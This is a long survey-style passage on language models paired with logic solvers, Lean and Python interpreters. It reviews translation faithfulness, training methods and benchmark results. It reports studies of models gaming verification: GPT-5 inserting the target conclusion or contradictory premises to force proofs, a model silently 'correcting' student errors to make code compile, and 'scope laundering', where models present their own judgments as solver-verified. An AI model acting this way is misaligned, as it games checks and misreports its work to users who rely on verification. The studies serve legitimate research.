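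*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the work of such a system into three steps. A language model formalizes the question, a solver decides whether the resulting formula can be satisfied, and a language model puts the result into words, which the paper calls narration. Only the solver's step carries a guarantee, and the solver can supply a certificate that other software can check. For `sat`, the certificate can be an arrangement that meets all the constraints, such as Ann, Bo, Cal, and for `unsat`, it can be a proof that no such arrangement exists. But the certificate concerns only the formula, so Z3 can certify its result for `cal != 1` as easily as for `cal != 3`.

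A language model can misreport the solver's result even when the formula is right. With the correct code, Z3 prints `unsat`, which here means that Bo must be last. A model that reads `unsat` as "no" would give the wrong answer.

### Errors that software reports and errors it does not

Solvers and provers reject code that breaks the rules of their language. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) list the common violations in first-order logic. A model may leave out a parenthesis, or use a variable without saying whether it means "for all" or "there exists". It may also write `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` for "the tiger sees the mouse" and later write `Sees(Mouse)`, which names only one animal. In each case the software stops and usually gives a message that helps locate the fault.

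An error of meaning produces no message, because the formula is grammatical. An earlier paper by the same group, *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs* (2024), gives the example of "All rabbits have fur" translated as

∃x (Rabbit(x) → Have(x, fur))

This formula means that there is something which, if it is a rabbit, has fur. Any turnip makes the formula true, since a turnip is not a rabbit. A solver accepts it and reasons correctly from a premise that contains almost no information. Some errors look like spelling mistakes but have the same effect. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) mentions a model that writes *like* in one formula and *likes* in another. The solver treats these as two unrelated relations and may miss a conclusion that depends on their being the same.

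Lean also can't detect when a problem has been mistranslated. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 145 Lean statements that compiled but failed a check for faithfulness to the original mathematics. Reviewers confirmed that 132 of them were translation errors. Some of the statements were true regardless of the facts, and others had assumptions that nothing could satisfy.

Sometimes a small change turns a theorem into a triviality. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. In the faithful Lean version, there is a point x at which the function is at least as large as at every point y. If the model swaps the order of the quantifiers, the statement becomes that for every y there is some x at which the function is at least as large as at y, which we can prove by choosing x = y. A third version leaves out the condition that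 the set is not empty, and is false because an empty set has no points. The English sentence doesn't mention this condition either, so a faithful translation sometimes has to include what a mathematician would take for granted.

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort errors of meaning into four kinds. A model can mistranslate a premise, omit one, fabricate one, or write premises that contradict each other. The arrival puzzle shows what each does to the solver's answers:

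| Error | What the model writes | Must Bo be last? | Must Ann be first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a < b and c ≠ 3 | Yes | No |
| Mistranslation | c ≠ 1 instead of c ≠ 3 | No | Yes |
| Omission | Nothing about Cal | No | No |
| Fabrication | An extra premise, a = 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Contradiction | An extra premise, b < a | Yes | Yes |

The mistranslation leads to wrong answers to both questions, but each of the other errors still leads to one right answer. Adding the premise that Ann is first doesn't change the answer to the question about Bo, because the real premises already settle it. A right answer is therefore weak evidence of a right translation. Huang and Deng count a formalization as faithful if the solver gives the same verdict on it as on the intended formula. That criterion is enough for a single question, but someone who stores the formulas and asks another question later may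 get a wrong answer.

### When the model chooses the premises

A model that writes both the premises and the proof can always get a proof assistant to accept the proof by adding the conclusion to the premises. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do this. They used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval, and gave them to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to write the premises, the conclusion and a proof in Lean, and could revise its code after an error message. The team ran every condition three times.

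At first the models wrote everything in one pass. In one condition they could answer true, false or uncertain. In another, they were given the answer to prove but could report failure. A third condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. Across these conditions, between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled.

If the models had distorted the premises to fit the requested answer, they should often have proved a conclusion when told it was true and its negation when told it was false. After the team removed problems with faulty premises or labels, this happened on at most 4 FOLIO problems for either model in either condition. It happened on up to 11 Multi-LogiEval problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous. When the requested answer was wrong, the models usually reported failure. When they were free to choose, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers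 were right. The team found no systematic gaming, which they define as errors that allow a proof a faithful translation would not.

Their evidence has a weak point. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 examine 124 cases in which a one-pass proof compiled but gave a wrong answer, and it judged the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful premises should give the right answer, so either the answer key was wrong, the English had more than one reasonable reading, or Claude missed an error. The team found examples of all three. When they manually checked 50 of Claude's judgments, they found six subtle errors that it had missed.

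The results changed when the team split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the premises and the conclusion, leaving the proof blank. It then received this text with the original problem and had to supply the proof without changing anything else. Despite this instruction, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases over the three runs. The team analyzed 105 of these. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion it was supposed to prove. In 17 it had added common knowledge, in 13 an invented premise, and in 12 a premise that contradicted the others, which makes any conclusion provable.

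GPT-5 seems to have added premises mostly when it was stuck. On problems where it added them in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts at the proof when it added them and 1.31 when it did not. The team acknowledges that the design may have encouraged this, because the model could not go back and correct a bad translation from the first stage. The additions are easy to catch, since a program can compare the two versions of the text.

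DeepSeek-R1 added a premise only once. Its errors came in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare. In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a statement about a place. It then needed a rule connecting the place with the games held there, but it added the conclusion as a premise instead. It still gave "uncertain" as its final answer. R1 translated the premise as a statement about the games, which made it identical to the conclusion. R1 wrote in its chain of thought that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The proof compiled, R1 correctly answered "true", and the judge did not flag the translation.

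The Tokyo example is mild, because most people would read the sentence as R1 did. But the only inference in the problem was the step from the place to the games, and R1 made it while translating, where Lean could not check it. In another case, R1 turned a design *by* Max into a design that Max adores, and the judge missed that too. We can't tell from the study how common such hidden mistranslations are, because the team had no reliable way to detect them.

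### How often models translate correctly

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked translations by hand in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. In their system, GPT-4.1 proposes loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop and that help prove the program correct. When an invariant fails, the model explains in words why it should have worked. A second call to a model turns each step of the explanation into a logical implication, and a solver tests it. In one explanation, the model inferred from j > m that j = m + 1. The solver rejected this because j could be larger than m + 1, and the model then added the missing limit on j.

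In ten sampled runs, the model translated 90 of 108 steps correctly (83.3%). Some errors came from confusing programs with mathematics. In a program, `x = x + 1` increases x by one, but as an equation it is a contradiction. In other cases, the model left out a condition from earlier in the explanation, or repeated the whole goal where the text only divided the problem into cases.

Translation errors compound just as errors in long calculations do. A model that translates each step correctly 83.3% of the time would translate ten independent steps without a mistake only about 16% of the time. In the sample, two of the ten runs contained no mistakes. In this system, though, a bad translation only wastes time, because it accepts an invariant only after a separate verifier, Frama-C, has tested it against the program itself. This final check doesn't use the model's translation of its explanation.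 The system solved 445 of 460 programs in at least one of five runs.

There is also evidence that models translate better than earlier tests suggested. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that most tests combine: choosing a vocabulary, such as numbered positions for the arrival puzzle, and writing formulas in it. The team supplied the vocabulary and had Z3 check whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on 94% of 159 sentences from a logic course and on 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 84% and 73%.

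Even the 80% is probably too low. The team looked at 302 FOLIO sentences on which both OpenAI models were consistently marked wrong, and found that the reference formula was faulty in 93. For "Some musicians love music", the dataset's formula has the same defect as the one about rabbits, while o3-mini correctly wrote that something is both a musician and a lover of music. The team also criticizes the scoring in earlier work. The usual FOLIO test scores a whole set of translations by the final verdict, so one bad sentence can count as much as ten. Another test, which compares formulas, can give full marks to a translation that uses "there exists" in place of "for all".

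To rule out memorized translations, the researchers altered the reference formulas on the spot and asked which version was closest to the sentence. o3-mini picked the right one at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence that it understood the formulas, but the study left the choice of vocabulary for future work. That choice caused the trouble in the Tokyo problem, where it was unclear whether winning medals was a relation to a place or to an event. Even at 94% accuracy per sentence, a model would translate six independent sentences correctly only about 69% of the time.

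### Ways to check a translation

The simplest remedy is to return the software's error messages to the model. As the results for Logic-LM and Draft-and-Prune showed, this makes more programs run without reliably making more of them correct. It can also introduce errors. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to find their mistakes. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and Lean would not compile the step as written. The model kept revising until the code compiled, and so silently corrected the mistake the system was supposed to find. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

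Another approach is to have the model translate the problem several times and trust a result on which the translations agree. This helps with random slips but not with a misreading that the model makes every time. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, measured how well various checks detect formulas that run and give the expected verdict but mean something else. They call a formula s equivalent to a trusted reference s* if a solver finds that neither of these can be true:

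s ∧ ¬s*  and  s* ∧ ¬s

This means that both formulas have exactly the same solutions. For the arrival puzzle, the order Ann, Bo, Cal satisfies the version with `cal != 1` but not the correct one, so the solver would find the error immediately. But a user with a trusted reference wouldn't need the model's translation. Singh and colleagues therefore used references only to label examples, and trained a 27-billion-parameter model to judge a translation from the problem and the code alone.

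Each method's score is how often it ranks an equivalent formula above a wrong one, with ties counting half, so guessing scores 0.5. Using only the solver's verdict also scores 0.5, because the right and wrong formulas being compared have the same verdict. Agreement among five translations scored 0.863, and the trained model scored 0.961. The text of some test problems appeared in the model's training data, but it still scored 0.955 without those problems. These are good results, but the model gives only a probability. It also learned to match the references, so it may approve a formula that leaves out something the references also leave out.

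A third kind of check translates the formula back into ordinary language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model turns a rule into a formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. At first, they were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model identified the faulty step and redid it. With Claude identifying the step, the share rose to between 85% and 95%.

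However, the check can easily miss a mistake in the first translation. If the model turns "Cal is not last" into c ≠ 1, an accurate translation back into English gives "Cal is not first", and accurately translating that sentence gives c ≠ 1 again, so the formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a condition lost in the first step may still be missing in the last. A mismatch is still a useful warning, because it tends to occur with rules that are hard to translate. The team used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions of the formulas. It classified them as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed the check, compared with 29% of those that failed. In tests by Singh and colleagues on a somewhat different set of formulas, a check of this kind scored only 0.578.

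Comparing the two English texts is more direct. Anyone who sees "Cal is not first" beside "Cal is not last" will notice the difference, and a language model can compare the sentences when there are too many for a person to read. *claimcheck* (2026) surveys such methods. One of them accepted all 60 correct formalizations in its test but rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect ones, depending on the kind of error.

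*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that if a theorem is already correctly stated in the proof assistant Lean, it doesn't matter how a model translates the proof. Once Lean accepts the proof without extra assumptions or gaps, the theorem is proved, so a person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on. A translation of a whole paper or book is much harder to verify, because a model can get each definition and theorem to compile by changing its meaning.

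None of these checks can find the right formula when the text allows several. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to determine a single formula. Such ambiguity is common in contracts. Suppose a contract says that the recipient may use confidential information solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed. This limits the recipient to purposes stated in the agreement if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, but otherwise it may not.

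### Results that no solver produced

The contract example comes from *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which labeled statements about real nondisclosure agreements as following from a clause, contradicting it, or neither. Under a strict logical standard, 71 statements that the original dataset had marked as following from a clause became "neither" because they needed an unstated assumption. The two people who applied the standard agreed on only 81% of the labels.

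Five language models translated the clauses and statements into logic. Each model then gave a classification in response to a prompt that asked for the result of running the solver. Separately, the team ran Z3 on the models' code, allowing three rounds of repair. The accuracy of the two methods, and the share of programs that were still unusable, were as follows, in percent:

| Model | Model gives the result | Z3 gives the result | Unusable programs |
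|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

The models were more accurate than Z3, but they often reported results that Z3 did not give. A model would report that a statement followed from the clause, as if a solver had shown it, when Z3 found that the formulas left the question open. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its frequency ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% when unusable programs are excluded. This happened partly because the prompt invited the models to present their own judgment as a solver's output. But a lawyer who read such a report would wrongly believe that software had verified the conclusion.

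The models were more accurate than Z3 because the formulas were often incomplete, and a model that has also read the contract can fill in what is missing, while Z3 cannot. Unusable programs also counted as wrong answers for Z3. Excluding those programs, Z3 was right about 59% of the time on Llama's code, about the same as Llama itself. The formulas also contained additions. For a clause about returning materials on request, one model added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't mention. In between 0.7% and 4.4% of cases, depending on the model, Z3 did better because the model overlooked something that its own formulas implied.

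Ordinary software can prevent invented results by running the solver itself and copying the verdict into the answer, as Huang and Deng recommend. For the arrival puzzle, the program would print "Yes, Bo must be last" after `unsat` and "No, Bo need not be last" after `sat`. A weaker safeguard is to check that the model has repeated the solver's verdict correctly, but a model could quote `unsat` and still conclude that Bo need not be last. To catch every such error, the software has to work out the right conclusion from the verdict, and it can then print that conclusion instead of checking the model's. Hostile text in the material a model reads can also distort its report of a correct result. Huang and Deng found that warnings in the prompt reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

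Having software copy the verdict works best for questions with a fixed set of answers. A model still has to write any explanation or plain-English plan the user wants. Someone also has to decide in advance what each verdict means, based on whether the code tests that Bo must be last or only that Bo can be. Copying also doesn't correct translation errors, so if the model has mistakenly written `cal != 1`, the software will copy the resulting verdict and report that Bo need not be last.

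## Models trained to run code, and what models do without it

Which three-digit numbers equal 11 times the sum of the squares of their digits? Working this out on paper takes a good deal of case-by-case algebra. But there are only 900 three-digit numbers, and a model that can run Python may decide to try them all:

```
print([n for n in range(100, 1000)
       if n == 11 * sum(int(d)**2 for d in str(n))])
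```

Python prints `[550, 803]`. PAL, which runs one program per problem, would return this as the answer. In *tool-integrated reasoning*, the software instead adds the output to the model's input, and the model continues writing. It may confirm that 11 × (5² + 5² + 0²) = 550, write another program, or give its answer.

The model can now react to an error message or an absurd result, such as a negative number of cars. But the answer is no longer guaranteed to be what the program printed, as it was in PAL, because the model writes the answer itself after a mixture of text, code and output, and may misread or ignore the output.

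### Learning when to run code

According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, developers first got models to use tools by prompting them, then by training them on examples, and more recently by rewarding them for results. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system trained on examples. GPT-4 solved problems from GSM8K and MATH by alternating between explanation, code and the code's output, and open models from Meta were trained to imitate about 16,000 of the solutions with correct answers. A version with 34 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MATH, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4 using a chain of thought and 51.8% for GPT-4 using PAL. The written explanations helped too, since a smaller version scored 44.6% with them and 36.8% without them.

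A model that only imitates examples learns to run code where the examples do, which may not be where it needs to. In *ReTool*, presented at ICLR, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used rewards to let a model learn when code helps. Before that, they had the model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Chinese model, imitate examples. To make these, they collected written solutions to mathematics problems and had a model replace the hand calculations with code and its output. They discarded any rewritten solution that no longer reached the right answer.

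The main training then repeated this loop:

1. The model receives a problem and starts writing.
2. When it writes the marker that ends a block of code, the software pauses it and runs the code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.
3. The software adds the output or error message to the text, and the model continues. It can run code as many times as it likes within the length limit.
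4. When the model gives a final answer, a simple rule compares it with the known answer. The reward is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.
5. An update to the model's weights makes the choices that led to rewards more probable.

The update uses a standard method called PPO. For each token the model wrote, let r be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Let A be an estimate of how much better the response turned out than expected. The update tries to increase

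min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is positive, there is nothing to gain from making a token more than 20% more probable in one round, which prevents sudden large changes. The update leaves out the sandbox's output, since the model didn't write it. Nothing in the reward depends on whether the code runs or whether the model uses what it returns.

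The scores on two years of the AIME competition, in percent, were:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Examples with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Examples and rewards, text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Examples and rewards, with code | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The text-only model trained for 1,080 steps, while the model with code trained for only 400. Each AIME score is an average over 32 attempts, which reduces the effect of luck, but there are only 30 problems a year. The model with code solved about eight more problems than the text-only model in 2024 and four more in 2025. The 2024 gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. ReTool also beat o1-preview on AIME in both years, but it scored 58.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 73.3% for o1-preview. Python is less useful for questions that depend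 mainly on knowing the science.

During ReTool training, the model's responses became about 40% shorter, while the code in them became nearly five times as long. Hu and colleagues describe ReTool as a way to reduce unnecessary tool calls, but by the end of training about 98% of the responses contained code. The model also learned to repair its programs without being given examples. After an error about an undefined function, it wrote, "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope," and corrected the code.

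### Solutions too long to write out

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two proofs that an interpreter lets a model reach solutions it could not reach in text. One proof uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that returns an unpredictable string of m bits for each input, and always the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution has to contain one of these strings. A model with access to the oracle can look it up, while a model without access can only guess, so

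P(solution without the oracle) = P(solution with the oracle) × 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 bits, the solution is about a million times less likely without the oracle. The proof is valid, but it assumes a function whose output nobody can work out by thinking. Python contains no such function, since a model could in principle carry out any Python program by hand, given enough room.

The other proof is about token limits. Suppose a model has a fixed token budget for everything it reads and writes, including code and its output. A strategy is feasible if the model has some chance of writing it out within that budget. Checking n numbers one at a time in text takes a number of tokens proportional to n, while a Python loop is about the same length for any n. So for every budget, there is a problem size at which checking all the numbers is feasible only with an interpreter. At 20 tokens per number, checking the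 900 three-digit numbers in text would take 18,000 tokens, and checking the 900,000 six-digit numbers would take 18 million.

This argument is much closer to real conditions, but it assumes that a model working in text must follow the same strategy as the program. In the six-digit version of the problem, two lines of reasoning can replace the program's 900,000 checks. The squares of six digits add up to at most 6 × 81 = 486, and 11 × 486 is only 5,346, so no six-digit number can qualify. The proof also assumes that the program's output is short. A program for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks is short, but if the 32,767 moves it prints go back into the model's input, they also count toward the budget. Finally, a strategy counts as feasible even if the model would almost never produce it.

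Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model. But the text-only model was the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than from Python. With 256 attempts, some correct answers may also be lucky.

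The model with Python did about 9% better even on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to computation. On one problem, it worked out a simple case by hand, got √3, and used Python to test that value in other cases. These tests suggested what to prove, and the model then turned to an algebraic proof.

### Computed checks in place of proofs

A program can settle a question about the digits of three-digit numbers by trying all 900, but no number of successful tests can settle a question about infinitely many numbers. For example, a program that tests n² + n + 41 for n = 0 to 39 finds only primes, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

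Models with Python sometimes overlook this difference, according to Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*. They gave seven models 1,000 competition problems for which code was helpful but not enough by itself, as judged by a language model. Each model tried the problems with and without Python. Where the final answers were correct, GPT-5 compared the two solutions for errors in logic, unjustified assumptions, unsuitable methods and mistakes in arithmetic. The results, in percent, were:

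| Model | Correct without Python | Correct with Python | GPT-5 preferred the solution with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

For five of the seven models, GPT-5 more often preferred the solution written without Python. The exceptions, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were also the models whose accuracy improved most with Python, so access to code doesn't always make arguments worse. With Python, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical errors and unjustified assumptions.

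The researchers also read ten of the most suspicious solutions from each model and found computation used in place of an argument in 54.3% of them. Because this sample was chosen for being suspicious, the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is. Telling GPT-4.1 to treat results from code only as hints improved its arguments in GPT-5's judgment, but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. Whether better arguments justify the lower accuracy depends on the user. An engineer who needs the minimum of a function may be satisfied with a careful numerical search, but a mathematician who wants to know why it is the minimum won't be. A model can't learn this distinction from ReTool's reward, which is the same for a guess supported by tests as for a proof.

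Running more code doesn't necessarily help either. When Lin and Xu changed their training to encourage earlier use of Python, the model went from running code an average of 1.3 times per problem to 3.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

### Tool calls that did not affect the answer

Some models can zoom in on part of a picture before answering a question about it. In August 2026, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested whether the enlarged pictures actually influence the answers. They compared open models with and without the zoom tool, and then replaced every enlarged picture with one from a random part of the same image. On V\*, a test about small details in large images, four of the models scored as follows, in percent:

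| Model | Without zoom | With zoom | Zoom returns random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 |

DeepEyes did just as well with random pictures, so its zooming was close to useless. To study single calls, the team measured how much more probable the correct answer was than the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, this gap widened by an average of 0.412 after it received the picture it requested, and by 0.359 after it received a random one. Most of the change therefore came from making a call at all, and only 0.053 came from what the picture showed.

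The team then sorted the runs by whether the calls were useful and well timed. Only 7.9% of DeepEyes's runs, 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's and 45.0% of Mini-o3's qualified, and these runs accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The team labels 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs "Calling Without Looking", which is misleading because the category includes runs in which the model was already nearly certain of the answer before it zoomed in. Qwen3-VL-8B was evidently looking at the pictures, though it often didn't need them. When the pictures were random, it often recognized that they weren't what it had requested and made another call, and it used up all its calls in 59.2% of the runs.

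Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer causes these habits, since a useless call before a right answer earns the same reward as a useful one. They haven't tested this by training models with different rewards. They also studied only zooming, and ReTool's large gains suggest that Python's output matters more often than a zoomed image does. But their results show that a record of tool calls, like a chain of thought, can make an answer look better supported than it is.

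### Olympiad proofs without tools

The strongest evidence that models can construct valid arguments without running code comes from mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, an experimental OpenAI reasoning model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points. That was just enough for a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 contestants did better. *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, in Scientific American, reports that three former medalists graded the proofs and that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. It therefore could not run code or use a proof checker. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Alexander Wei of OpenAI, who said the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in natural language.

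*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced a similar result for Google DeepMind. The model also scored 35 points, and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reported that the competition's organizers graded it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google AI Cracks Gold at Maths Olympiad with Gemini Deep Think*, the Gemini model worked in natural language within the contestants' time limit, unlike AlphaProof the year before. It did not need Lean, but only OpenAI stated explicitly that its model had no tools of any kind.

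These results are more informative about reasoning than a high AIME score, because the AIME requires only a number, while Olympiad graders read the whole argument. The Olympiad problems are also new each year, so the models could not have memorized the solutions, though they had surely seen similar methods. The results are strong evidence that language models can write long chains of valid steps without outside software. But Olympiad proofs are usually a few pages long and seldom involve thousands of repetitive operations, so the results don't show whether the same models could write out the moves for a large Tower of Hanoi.

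### The unit distance proof

In May 2026, a reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart give n − 1 such pairs in a straight line and nearly 2n in a square grid. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only a little faster than n, and more slowly than n¹⁺ᶜ for any fixed c above zero.

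Quanta Magazine asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether anything outside the model's chain of thought, such as Lean, had contributed to the proof. Bubeck replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean." By his account, the model had no proof checker. His reply doesn't mention Python, and outsiders can't confirm exactly what the model used without the original chain of thought.

Subbarao Kambhampati attributes part of the success of current AI systems to the ordinary software around them, which guides and checks the models' output, as Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. If Bubeck is right, such software doesn't explain the unit distance proof. The proof is strong evidence against the view that models only reproduce solutions they have seen, but it doesn't resolve the doubts about trace faithfulness. We also can't infer from one success how many other open problems the model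 tried and failed to solve.

### Unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists who had not published the answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. In one problem, the model has to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions and solve the resulting equations numerically.

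The researchers tested each model once with web access and once without, and let it write and run code both times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access and 46 without, at an average cost of about two dollars per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Chandra and colleagues take the small effect of web access as a sign that the models have memorized much of the physics literature, because many of the problems depend on formulas from specialized papers.

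A model can know the formulas without knowing the answers. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to prepare their problems, so the researchers can't rule out that solutions leaked into training data. But the researchers had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, until the physicists checked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. A model that had memorized those solutions would have repeated the mistakes.

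Other models made errors that resemble the failures on altered riddles. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. On another problem, Opus 5.5 used starting values from a paper instead of the ones in the question. Without web access, Astra wrongly called two problems impossible. So in late 2026, familiar material can still mislead some models, though the best ones solve nearly all of these problems.

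The test shows that a model with an interpreter can usually set up a difficult calculation correctly. Setup mistakes were the main source of error in the early experiments with word problems. The test provides no evidence about how well the models calculate without code, because they could always run it. The physicists had also already decided what to calculate. In the researchers' experience, current models are not good at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a related but easier problem when the original is too hard.

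### Proofs that a program checks

*TheoPhysEval* graded only the final numbers, so a correct answer could still follow from a faulty derivation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) presents a test that leaves less room for this. The model has to write a proof in a very simple formal language, and a program checks every step. The checker tolerates small slips in notation and identifies the first real error. The statements consist of abstract symbols, so knowledge of blocks, kiwis or physics doesn't help. For example, a model might have to derive q from "p or q" and "not p", though the actual problems are much harder.

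The test separates models that score similarly on MATH-500, where GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91%. On one set of proofs in simple propositional logic, the same models scored 35%, 49% and 94%. On a harder set, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou contrast this with o4-mini's 99.5% on AIME 2025, but OpenAI reported that score for o4-mini with a Python interpreter, so part of the contrast may be due to the tool.

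The proof checker graded the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou chose problems that they thought models couldn't easily solve by writing a program, and they argue that no standard algorithm exists for writing such proofs. That claim is too strong for propositional logic, where a textbook method always produces a proof, although the proof may be extremely long. Writing a program that finds short proofs in an unfamiliar language would still be a substantial project.

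The strongest recent models did well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solved the hardest ones. Many failed proofs had a good overall strategy but contained errors in individual steps, much as in the puzzle experiments. But these proofs are only a few pages long, so the models can't have failed because they ran out of space to write them.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often include a step in a proof that they reject as invalid when asked about it separately. For instance, a model might infer p from "p or q" halfway through a proof, but correctly answer that p doesn't follow when asked only about that inference. Even the best models did this. The finding suggests that models can recognize whether a step is valid but don't always use that ability when writing a proof. People also make mistakes they would notice on rereading, so this doesn't show that models can't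 reason. But it is a good reason to check each step of a model's proof, even when the model can answer questions about each step correctly.

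## Whether delegating the steps counts as reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues, who ran the Apple puzzle experiments, explain in an appendix why they didn't let models write code. They compare their tests to a mathematics exam in which a student has to work out an integral by hand. Software could do it instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. They add that programs for their puzzles are well known and probably in the models' training data, so a model could produce one without understanding the puzzle. In their view, tools make an AI system more useful and raise its scores but do not improve its reasoning.

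The comparison works best when the software does what the exam tests. Integration software both chooses a method and carries it out, so a student who types in the integral shows very little understanding. Python has no built-in method for the Tower of Hanoi, so whoever writes the program must first see that moving 15 disks can be reduced to moving 14 disks twice. After that, the 32,767 moves require only care. A student who wrote a program for integration would show a better grasp of the subject than one who got a single integral right. On this view, choosing and writing the right procedure is reasoning, and perhaps most of the reasoning required to solve the problem.

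This reply fails if the model has memorized the program. But a model can also memorize a procedure and carry out the steps itself, as children do long division without knowing why it works. Memorization is therefore a problem even when code is banned, though changing the puzzle can remove it. Suppose a disk may move only to a neighboring peg, so it can't go directly between the first and third. The usual program now prints illegal moves. Moving n disks from the first peg to the third requires moving the n − 1 smaller disks to the third peg, the largest to the middle, the smaller ones back to the first, the largest to the third, and the smaller ones to the third again. Three disks then take 26 moves instead of 7. A model that rewrites the program correctly has done more than recite the old one, although this variant is also in textbooks and a serious test would need stranger rules.

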